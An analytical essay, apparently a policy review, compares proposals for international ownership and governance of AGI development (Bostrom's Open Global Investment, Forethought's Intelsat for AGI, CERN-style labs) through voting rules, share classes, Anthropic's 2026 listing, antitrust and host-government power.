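The class B investors own half as much of the company as the foreign fund but have five times as many votes. If the founders hold class A shares, the class B investors can outvote everyone else combined. If the founders hold class C shares instead, they control the company with only 0.2% of its equity.

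If one holder owns a fraction *f* of the equity in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the holder's voting share is *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*). The holder has a majority when *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). Control therefore takes about 9.1 per cent of the equity with ten-vote shares and about 0.1 per cent with thousand-vote shares. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, 0.1 per cent would cost $1.5 billion.

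Bostrom does not specify whether the 20 per cent limit applies to shares or to votes. If it applied only to shares, a country that bought 20 per cent of the company in class B shares could have 71 per cent of the votes if everyone else held class A shares. To stop one country from taking control, the limit would have to apply to votes.

### What a foreign state would get

A foreign state that bought shares would receive part of any distributed profit and, depending on the class of share, some votes. If AGI Corp were a public benefit corporation, the state could sue in American courts if the company neglected its public purpose. Like any government dealing with a foreign company, the state could still regulate AGI Corp's products at home, put diplomatic pressure on the US government and, as a last resort, seize any of the company's data centres on its territory.

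A country that bought shares would not control where AGI Corp sold its AI. Bostrom accepts that the American government might restrict exports of the best models, so a country could own a fifth of the company and still be unable to use its main product. Shareholders would also have no treaty right to access, to technology or to a say in American regulation. For these reasons, he expects countries such as China to continue their own AGI projects even if they own shares and trust the United States to respect them. He hopes only that investing would make them somewhat less hurried.

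Taxes would also favour the host. If AGI Corp made a taxable profit of $100 billion, the American government would collect $21 billion at the federal corporate rate without owning any shares. A foreign state with 10 per cent of the equity would have a claim to $7.9 billion of the remainder. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI because they could more easily negotiate tax exemptions within a treaty.

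### The host government and the risk of seizure

The American government would have more power over AGI Corp than most of its shareholders. It could set safety standards, vet technical staff, block a product or halt work on more capable models. In a reply to readers, Bostrom described this as something of a "dual veto", because a risky model would need the support of both the company and the government, whereas one built in a government laboratory would need only the government's.

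Two vetoes are safer than one only if the company and the government disagree about a danger. Both would gain from a powerful model, the company through sales and the government through taxes and military strength. Foreign shareholders would have no veto unless they held enough votes to control the company.

Ordinary regulation might also be too slow if AI improved very quickly. Bostrom therefore suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. These measures would help the government understand what the company was doing, but they would also make a government takeover easier.

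The United States already has a lot of control over its defence contractors without owning them. It is their main customer, and it can restrict their exports and require them to put its orders first. A government committee can block foreign investments, cap foreign ownership or limit foreign investors' votes. Without a special waiver, a 20 per cent Chinese stake in AGI Corp would have little chance of approval. Bostrom thinks an AGI company could be a more tempting target than an arms manufacturer, because it might earn enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

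Expropriation, the seizure of private property by a state, is a serious risk for investors. In the full version of OGI, the American government would promise not to nationalise AGI Corp, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom relies partly on self-interest to keep this promise credible. If politically powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. AGI Corp could also keep data centres and copies of its model weights abroad, so that the government could not seize everything at once.

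He also suggests a technical safeguard. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down. The mechanism has the same weaknesses as the kill switches in MacAskill's plan.

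Bostrom's main legal argument is that American law protects property better than it protects international agreements. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue to enforce this. Bostrom recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full atomic cooperation between their countries after the Second World War. Congress ended it in 1946 with the McMahon Act, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

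That example is weaker than it looks because the Senate had never ratified the wartime agreements as a treaty. The constitutional protection also has limits. Compensation would replace a foreign investor's money but not its votes, and the government can often reduce a company's value through regulation without paying anything. Sanctions laws also allow the president to freeze foreign assets, as the United States did with Russian central bank reserves in 2022. The protection is therefore least reliable for rival states, the investors Bostrom most wants to reassure.

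One reader objected that under President Trump the United States could not credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom replied that international investors still wanted American assets, which suggested that they trusted American property law more than the country's other commitments. Investor demand is reasonable evidence about ordinary shares and bonds, but weaker evidence about a company that the government might come to regard as essential to national security.

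Another reader doubted that the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom answered that this made a Chinese version less likely, but no less desirable if China could provide the necessary assurances.

### Comparison with Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares OGI with a "Manhattan Project for AGI", run by the American government alone, and with projects modelled on CERN and Intelsat. He argues against the national project on grounds of inclusiveness, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything.

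To calculate the Gini coefficient, one ranks the world's people from the smallest stake to the largest and plots their cumulative share of ownership. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. In a nationalised project, 95.8 per cent of the world's people own nothing, and Bostrom generously assumes that the other 4.2 per cent, the Americans, have equal stakes. The region under the curve is then a triangle with an area of 0.021, so the coefficient is 0.958. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

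The same method does not favour OGI over a coalition. The nine founding countries in Intelsat for AGI have a little under a tenth of the world's people. If their citizens held equal stakes and nobody else held any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range for shares. Under MacAskill's plan, those citizens' stakes would be unequal, which would raise the coefficient, but the plan also reserves some equity for other countries, which would lower it.

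Bostrom's argument about incentives is stronger. AI companies and their investors would rather sell shares than lose their business to a government or an international laboratory. Foreign governments that bought shares could profit from the leading project without overtaking it. Private investors could also supply most of the money, whereas a CERN or Intelsat for AGI would need very large contributions from governments. Forethought's plan would reduce those contributions by selling non-voting equity to companies.

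Bostrom stresses that Open Global Investment could start quickly, because companies already have researchers, data centres and a legal form that courts understand, while a treaty organisation could take years to set up. A CERN for AGI would also have to protect its secrets while employing people from many countries, and it might work more slowly than a company. These points matter most if AGI is close. If it is decades away, governments have time to negotiate, and Bostrom accepts that a CERN for AGI might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers. He also thinks an official collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company.

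The speed advantage applies mainly to the parts of OGI that already exist. The American government, and perhaps Congress, would have to act to provide lasting guarantees against nationalisation or to give Chinese investors special permission. A single leading company would also need help to suppress its rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that none of the models would create a worldwide monopoly without further measures.

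### What investors could buy in late 2026

When Bostrom published the paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private companies. Large investors in friendly countries could probably negotiate to buy their shares, but most people could invest only indirectly, through listed companies such as SoftBank. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were listed, but small groups controlled both.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November with an offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion, including the sale of extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, the shares sold were about 6 per cent of the company.

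Foreign states could take part through state-backed investors, as some did with Anthropic. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, already one of Anthropic's largest investors, planned to keep its stake after the IPO (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026). Qatar's fund had invested again in an earlier $65 billion funding round (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). The state-backed Abu Dhabi investor MGX also did well from the IPO (Fitzgerald, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

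The votes were much less open than the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before a listing, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Right to profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
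| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The single class F share goes further than Bostrom's thousand-vote shares because it gives the founders a voting majority without any economic stake. A state that bought a fifth of all class A shares would have about 10 per cent of the general vote and normally could not change the outcome. As *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains, class A holders could still affect the outcome if most of the founders failed to agree, because the class F votes would then follow the split among class A votes. The class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders remaining for 90 days.

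The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, is a separate check on the founders. It is closer to Bostrom's hope that organisations with a public mission would help run AGI Corp, but foreign governments do not choose its trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

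Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and a subsidiary of Taiwan's TSMC. According to Lichtenberg, it put roughly another 5 per cent of the company into its Public Benefit Fund as class N shares. This resembles the charitable ownership in Bostrom's example, except that the fund is Anthropic's own and its shares carry no votes.

Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Many founders fear losing control to new investors, so Bostrom himself had suggested multiple classes as a way to persuade them to list. But this concession removes much of the influence that open investment was supposed to offer foreigners.

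It also weakens the Gini argument. If seven people hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and the rest are distributed like shares worldwide, the coefficient for votes rises from about 0.91 to 0.955, almost the same as Bostrom's figure for a nationalised project.

### Wealth, founders and poor countries

One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that the ability to buy shares is an arbitrary way to choose who controls AGI, since it rewards wealth rather than wisdom or concern for others. Bostrom concedes that ownership would be unequal, but argues that most people would have even less influence over the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a private company. Pension funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and could let those people decide how to vote.

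Large fund managers already vote on behalf of many savers, and Bostrom compares them to elected representatives. The comparison is too generous to the managers, because savers who dislike how a fund votes usually can't remove its manager the way voters can remove a representative. They can only take their money elsewhere.

Some also worry that the people running a company could make a superintelligence serve them rather than the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of charities also misuse their positions, so critics would need to show that the problem is worse in companies. He thinks the answer may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge. If founders hold most of the votes, other shareholders would have few ways to replace them.

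The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to rewarding the founders and early investors at all. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he thought another AI company would increase the risk of human extinction. In his view, OGI would legitimise an enormous windfall for people who had made the world more dangerous. Anthropic's value has since risen about 1,500-fold, although early investors gained less because the company issued new shares.

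Bostrom answered that societies do not usually confiscate gains from people who followed the existing rules, and that moral criticism might be a better response. He would allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, as long as they did not approach 100 per cent. His example is an extra 10 per cent on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1 per cent of GDP. Neither threshold would affect Anthropic's founders at the listing price. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million class A shares, worth $20 billion at that price, while 1 per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would not reduce their votes through the class F share.

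Another commenter would accept open investment only if regulators made the company spend most of the money on safety research and if existing owners gave up much of their stake. The second condition would address Wei Dai's objection more directly than a tax. It would also remove one of OGI's main attractions, that the current owners have little reason to oppose it.

Price is the most immediate obstacle for poor countries. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a stake in proportion to population would cost about $190 per person. That is 0.2 per cent of yearly output per person in Singapore, 7 per cent in India, and more than a third in a country that produces $500 per person. Bostrom suggests that charities, or ideally a fund under United Nations control, could buy shares on behalf of such countries, but his model does not reserve any for them.

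Bostrom also considers the possibility that AGI creates so much wealth that small stakes hardly matter, though he does not rely on it. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each and gave away 0.1 per cent, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. But the wealth might never appear, its owners might become less generous, and the prospect is unlikely to reassure governments deciding today whether to join a race. Countries without shares would also have no legal claim to the gift, whereas MacAskill's treaty would give states in good standing a fixed part of the profit.

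## Whether states and companies would accept such terms

Governments need only buy shares to take part in Open Global Investment. The other designs require states to give up some control over frontier AI, and most also require companies to hand over research or computing power. The voting rules of existing organisations are some evidence of what states will accept. What a consortium could afford, and how long it could stay ahead, can be judged partly from the AI market of 2026.

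### What the United States has accepted

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and assumes that it would not accept less influence. Its record in other international organisations suggests that it cares more about blocking decisions than about passing them alone. At the International Monetary Fund it has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, enough to veto decisions that require 85 per cent. It accepted a cap of 40 per cent at Intelsat after 1973. At ITER it has 9.1 per cent, the same as China, but the most important decisions need unanimity.

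With 34 per cent of the votes, the United States could veto any decision in a consortium that decided everything by two thirds. An American government that thought it could build AGI alone within a few years would probably ask for more than a veto. Congress pulled the United States out of ITER, the international fusion project, in the late 1990s, even though nobody expected the project to produce commercial power for decades. The United States rejoined in 2003.

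A dispute over voting power seems to have been one of several reasons the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Forethought tentatively concludes that the Authority lost the United States as a member because developing countries refused weighted voting, but the official record includes other objections. In January 1982 President Reagan asked for a role in decisions that reflected each state's interests and financial contributions. He also objected to limits on production and to rules that forced companies to share technology. That July he announced that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the Authority.

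A 1994 agreement on implementing the convention's mining rules met most of these objections. Each state still has one vote on the Authority's 36-member Council, but the United States would have a guaranteed seat in a group of four large consumers of minerals. If three of those four oppose an important decision, it fails. President Clinton sent the agreement to the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes. The full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators said they would oppose the convention, exactly enough to defeat it.

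The lack of weighted votes therefore explains part of the American refusal in 1982, but little of the continued refusal since 1994. A consortium could copy the Authority's compromise and give vetoes to groups of similar states instead of unequal votes to individual ones. It would also need terms that Congress would approve. Joining would not necessarily require a treaty, since the United States joined the International Monetary Fund under an ordinary statute, which needs only a majority in each house.

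The United States has also been able to act outside the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under a 1980 American law. A state that can mine the seabed or develop AGI alone has less to lose by staying out of an international body.

### What smaller states have accepted

Forethought thinks weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies. Its main evidence is that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have recently joined organisations in which they have few votes. These are the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China led in founding, and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the rescue fund for countries that use the euro. The table compares the rules in their founding treaties with MacAskill's plan.

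| Organisation | Largest member's votes | A smaller member's votes | What a major decision needs | Can the smaller member block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM | Germany, 27% | Netherlands, 5.7% | No votes against | Yes |
| AIIB | China, about 26% | United Kingdom, about 3% | Three quarters of the votes and two thirds of the members | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States, 52% | Average ally, 1.9% | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No |

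The ESM is weak evidence that states will accept small voting shares, because a loan normally needs the agreement of every member that votes. The Netherlands can therefore block one with only 5.7 per cent of the votes. In an emergency, 85 per cent of the votes is enough, and only Germany, France and Italy can each block a loan alone.

The AIIB is better evidence, because the United Kingdom joined without a veto and against American advice. But the United Kingdom had little at stake. It promised about $3 billion of capital and had to pay in only about $610 million. If MacAskill's eight allies split their share of the cost equally, each would pay $21 billion for a trillion-dollar training run, or 34 times as much. Members can also withdraw from a bank fairly easily. Canada froze its activity at the AIIB in 2023 after a Canadian executive resigned and said that the Chinese Communist Party dominated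 the bank, which the AIIB denied.

China can block the most important decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), but it cannot pass anything without other members. No member has a majority there, so the bank is not evidence that allies would accept 52 per cent for the United States. The closest precedent for that is Intelsat's interim agreements, which were temporary.

The allies might object most to the rule on money, because under MacAskill's plan the United States could set the budget alone. Forethought notes that organisations usually apply their strictest voting rules to decisions about money, security and amendments. The World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency both require two thirds of the votes to approve a budget.

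Fixed shares can also cause trouble later. China produces about 17 per cent of the world's output but has about 6 per cent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund. Governments agreed in 2010 to shift some votes to emerging economies, but the reform needed US approval, which Congress did not give until the end of 2015. By then China had organised the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The new bank did little harm to existing ones, but a rival AGI project would defeat the main purpose of a consortium.

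### Whether public money could buy control

The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026). Not all of that money pays for AI, but the companies also use their profits to build data centres. The proposed public budgets are much smaller. The table converts euros at $1.15 to the euro.

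| Proposal | Cost | As a share of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's Lab, initial cost | $15 billion | 5% |
| CFG's CERN for AI, yearly average | $12 billion | 4% |
| Public money that the EU hopes for in seven gigafactories, total | $12 billion | 4% |
| The eight allies' part of a trillion-dollar training run | $167 billion | 56% |
| The whole training run | $1 trillion | 333% |

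The first three budgets could pay for a respectable laboratory, but not for one that overtook every company. The allies could afford the fourth. Together they produce roughly $20 trillion a year, so $167 billion is about 0.8 per cent of their annual output, though it would buy them only 15 per cent of the project.

A newer European project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is smaller still. Seven states and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026 to build a non-profit research laboratory. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers. A GPU is the type of chip that companies use to train most AI models.

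The public contribution equals about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. CFG wanted 200,000 superchips with two GPUs each, or 35 times as many GPUs. If each of EFAI's chips performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a year's allowance would provide about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a single run at MacAskill's limit of 10^27 FLOP would use the laboratory's entire allowance for almost three years.

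Buying half of a leading company instead of building a rival would not necessarily give states control of it. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the general votes. Half of the company would cost about $750 billion at the price of its November listing, which is less than 4 per cent of the eight allies' yearly output.

The host government has cheaper ways to gain influence over a company. In June 2025 the American government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to a Japanese rival. The share gives the government a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters, although it bought no ordinary equity. Two months later the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board, and promised to vote with the directors on most questions. A government can therefore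 use its regulatory power over a company to gain influence without buying a stake. Foreign governments without that power have to pay for a stake, which may still give them no influence.

### A lead of about three months

Most of the designs need the consortium to stay well ahead of other developers, so that members can slow down when a model looks dangerous. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company, so a coalition of American allies could not order it to stop.

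A three-month lead would leave little time for caution. In the earlier example of a consortium that votes every three months, a member whose secret project was three months behind could catch up by blocking a single vote.

A real consortium might do better than this. Other developers can improve their models by distilling stronger ones, which they could not do if the consortium kept its best models to itself. The leading companies may also have better models than the ones they sell, in which case the public comparison understates their lead. Both effects are hard to measure from outside.

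MacAskill's training limit would help more, at least against developers who obeyed it. At the growth rates used earlier, the largest training runs now use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so a project that trained on three to ten times as much would use 6 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28. Developers outside the project could use no more than 10^27. If their methods became three times more efficient every year, they would need between 20 months and almost three years to match the project's model, and by then the project could have trained a more capable one. But this works only if China enforces the limit or cannot get enough chips to exceed it. The limit would also not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded.

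How much other states would give up to join also depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call this gap the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). If progress is fast and the premium is large, the United States has the means and motive to restrict access, so a vote in the leading project would be worth a great deal. If the premium is small, a government can download a model that is nearly as good and keep its independence.

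This makes a consortium hard to found soon, because states have little reason to accept a junior role while the gap is three months. By the time the gap is large, the leader may no longer need them. The Carnegie analysis suggests that in the meantime smaller countries could seek a position in the supply chain that gives them leverage, which would be useful in almost every future it considers. ASML already gives the Netherlands such a position, and a government that has one can bargain for access without joining a consortium.

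### Antitrust law and what companies would give up

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

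The suit's allegations are unproven, and public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract. But several of the designs would require one. Companies in Brundage's coalition would share research secrets and agree on when to build more capable models, which is much closer than public statements are to what antitrust law forbids.

The suit also reveals a weakness in Bostrom's suggestion that AGI Corp could buy its competitors if the American government did not enforce antitrust law. Private parties in the United States can also bring antitrust cases and recover three times their losses if they win. A government promise not to enforce the law would not bind them, so AGI Corp would need a legal exemption.

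Congress could address the antitrust problem by writing a statute for the consortium, as it wrote the Communications Satellite Act for COMSAT. The Defense Production Act already provides a narrower route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence, and officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a consortium that companies start by themselves, but a much smaller one to a project backed by the American government.

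It is harder to say whether companies would want to join, but their recent behaviour suggests that they prefer common standards to common ownership. OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that the White House has an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six frontier developers and may let the industry set up such a body.

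Altman and Amodei took a similar position at a high-level UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and report incidents. Amodei asked for systems to verify what models can do and for narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Companies would keep their models, staff and profits under all of these measures.

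The private partners that the Élysée names for EFAI fit the same pattern. AMD makes chips and Schwarz Digits sells cloud services, so both could gain customers from a public laboratory, and neither would have to give up a leading model.

A consortium could make membership easier for AI developers to accept by restricting less. One note in Forethought's series argues that an international project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to build the rest, so they could still sell models for forecasting or medicine. The note presents this as a way to win industry support but leaves open whether it is technically possible. Doubt is reasonable, since a model that writes excellent software is already some way towards automating AI research.

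### Votes after one member has AGI

Even if everyone signed, the agreement might fail when it mattered most, after the consortium had built AGI. Other members can influence the host because it needs their money, chips, researchers and markets, but an AGI might supply substitutes for all four. Forethought warns that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. If that happened, no court or army could make the project obey a vote.

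Game theorists describe the problem with a simple condition. Suppose that cooperation is worth *v* a year to the host, that breaking the agreement would bring a single gain of *g*, and that the host values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. It has a reason to keep the agreement only if

*g* ≤ *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, future cooperation is worth nine times *v*. With *v* at $100 billion, the host would resist any temptation below $900 billion. If AGI let the host replace most of what its partners supplied and *v* fell to $10 billion, that threshold would fall to $90 billion. AGI would also increase the temptation, *g*, perhaps enormously.

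An episode in June 2026 suggests how a host might behave. Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, Winter-Levy writes, the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to both Mythos and its more limited public version, Fable. An order to the company was enough, without sending soldiers into a data centre. The government later lifted the restrictions.

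The episode shows that a host can withdraw access within days. It does not test whether the United States would break an agreement with members, because the foreign users had no treaty, equity or votes. The reversal is mildly reassuring, but it came when the United States still needed its allies' chips and customers.

One possible reply is that AGI would not immediately end the host's dependence on its allies. Even a brilliant AI would need time to build chip factories and power stations, and the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy assumes at least three to five years before a decisive military advantage. Meanwhile, the allies could still withhold machines or parts. This reply is strong if progress in the physical world is slow, but robots that could quickly build more robots would weaken it.

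Another reply is that members could agree on the AI's constitution beforehand and train it to refuse to serve one country against the rest. A government that seized it would then gain much less. But the host might retrain a stolen model, so this protection depends on safeguards such as the divided weights and kill switches in MacAskill's plan. It also requires a reliable way to give an AI lasting values, which nobody has yet.

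A third, weaker reply is based on history. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to impose a world government. In 1949 it helped found NATO, which decides by consensus. But it had few bombs for most of that period, and unlike an AGI, the bombs could not do its partners' work.

Governments might also postpone the bargain until AGI is near. Another Forethought note proposes a convention that would take effect when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties. A month fits within a three-month lead but is very little time to draft a treaty, since Intelsat's interim agreements took two years. The note also expresses uncertainty about whether enforcement would work.

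If votes lose their force once AGI exists, the most valuable votes are the earlier ones, on where to put the computers, what the AI's constitution contains and whether to start a training run. A right to future profit would be worth much less, because a host that no longer needed its partners could stop paying. An ally with limited bargaining power should therefore use it to secure these early votes before asking for a larger dividend.

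### What governments have endorsed

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but as a forum for governance and sharing technology rather than a joint developer of AGI.

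In 2026 support for international oversight grew. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries and of the President of the European Commission. They asked for three things:

- mandatory testing before companies release a model, with independent evaluation;
- common standards and shared reports of serious incidents;
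- an effort by UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds.

The call does not mention joint development, ownership or votes. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, four of MacAskill's nine founders, signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The institution in the third request would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency more than CERN.

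Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) affirmed a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence". This is closer to the language of a consortium, but countries could meet a common responsibility through separate national projects.

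Other agreements concern access. During the American cut-off in June, the G7 group of rich democracies pitched a "trusted partnership" for sharing frontier models to the heads of AI companies (Rose, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which aims to speed up discovery with AI, widen researchers' access to advanced computing, and experiment with new ways to fund science (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). The United States was therefore willing to endorse cooperation on using AI, which is a much smaller step than sharing control of the best models.

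EFAI goes furthest towards joint development. Its founding states are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the Élysée, the laboratory will pursue open research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). EFAI would work alongside Europe's AI companies, so its founders have endorsed a shared laboratory but not a monopoly on AGI.

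The Commission has promised to speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) for the project, a legal form the EU created in 2022 for projects involving at least three member states. Each state that contributes gets voting rights, and if companies or other outsiders join, the member states must together keep a majority of the votes. The private partners could therefore supply most of EFAI's cash but could not outvote the governments in the EDIC. Within that limit, the founders can choose between equal and weighted votes when they write the EDIC's statutes. Because the laboratory is a non-profit, they will not have to agree on how to divide profits.
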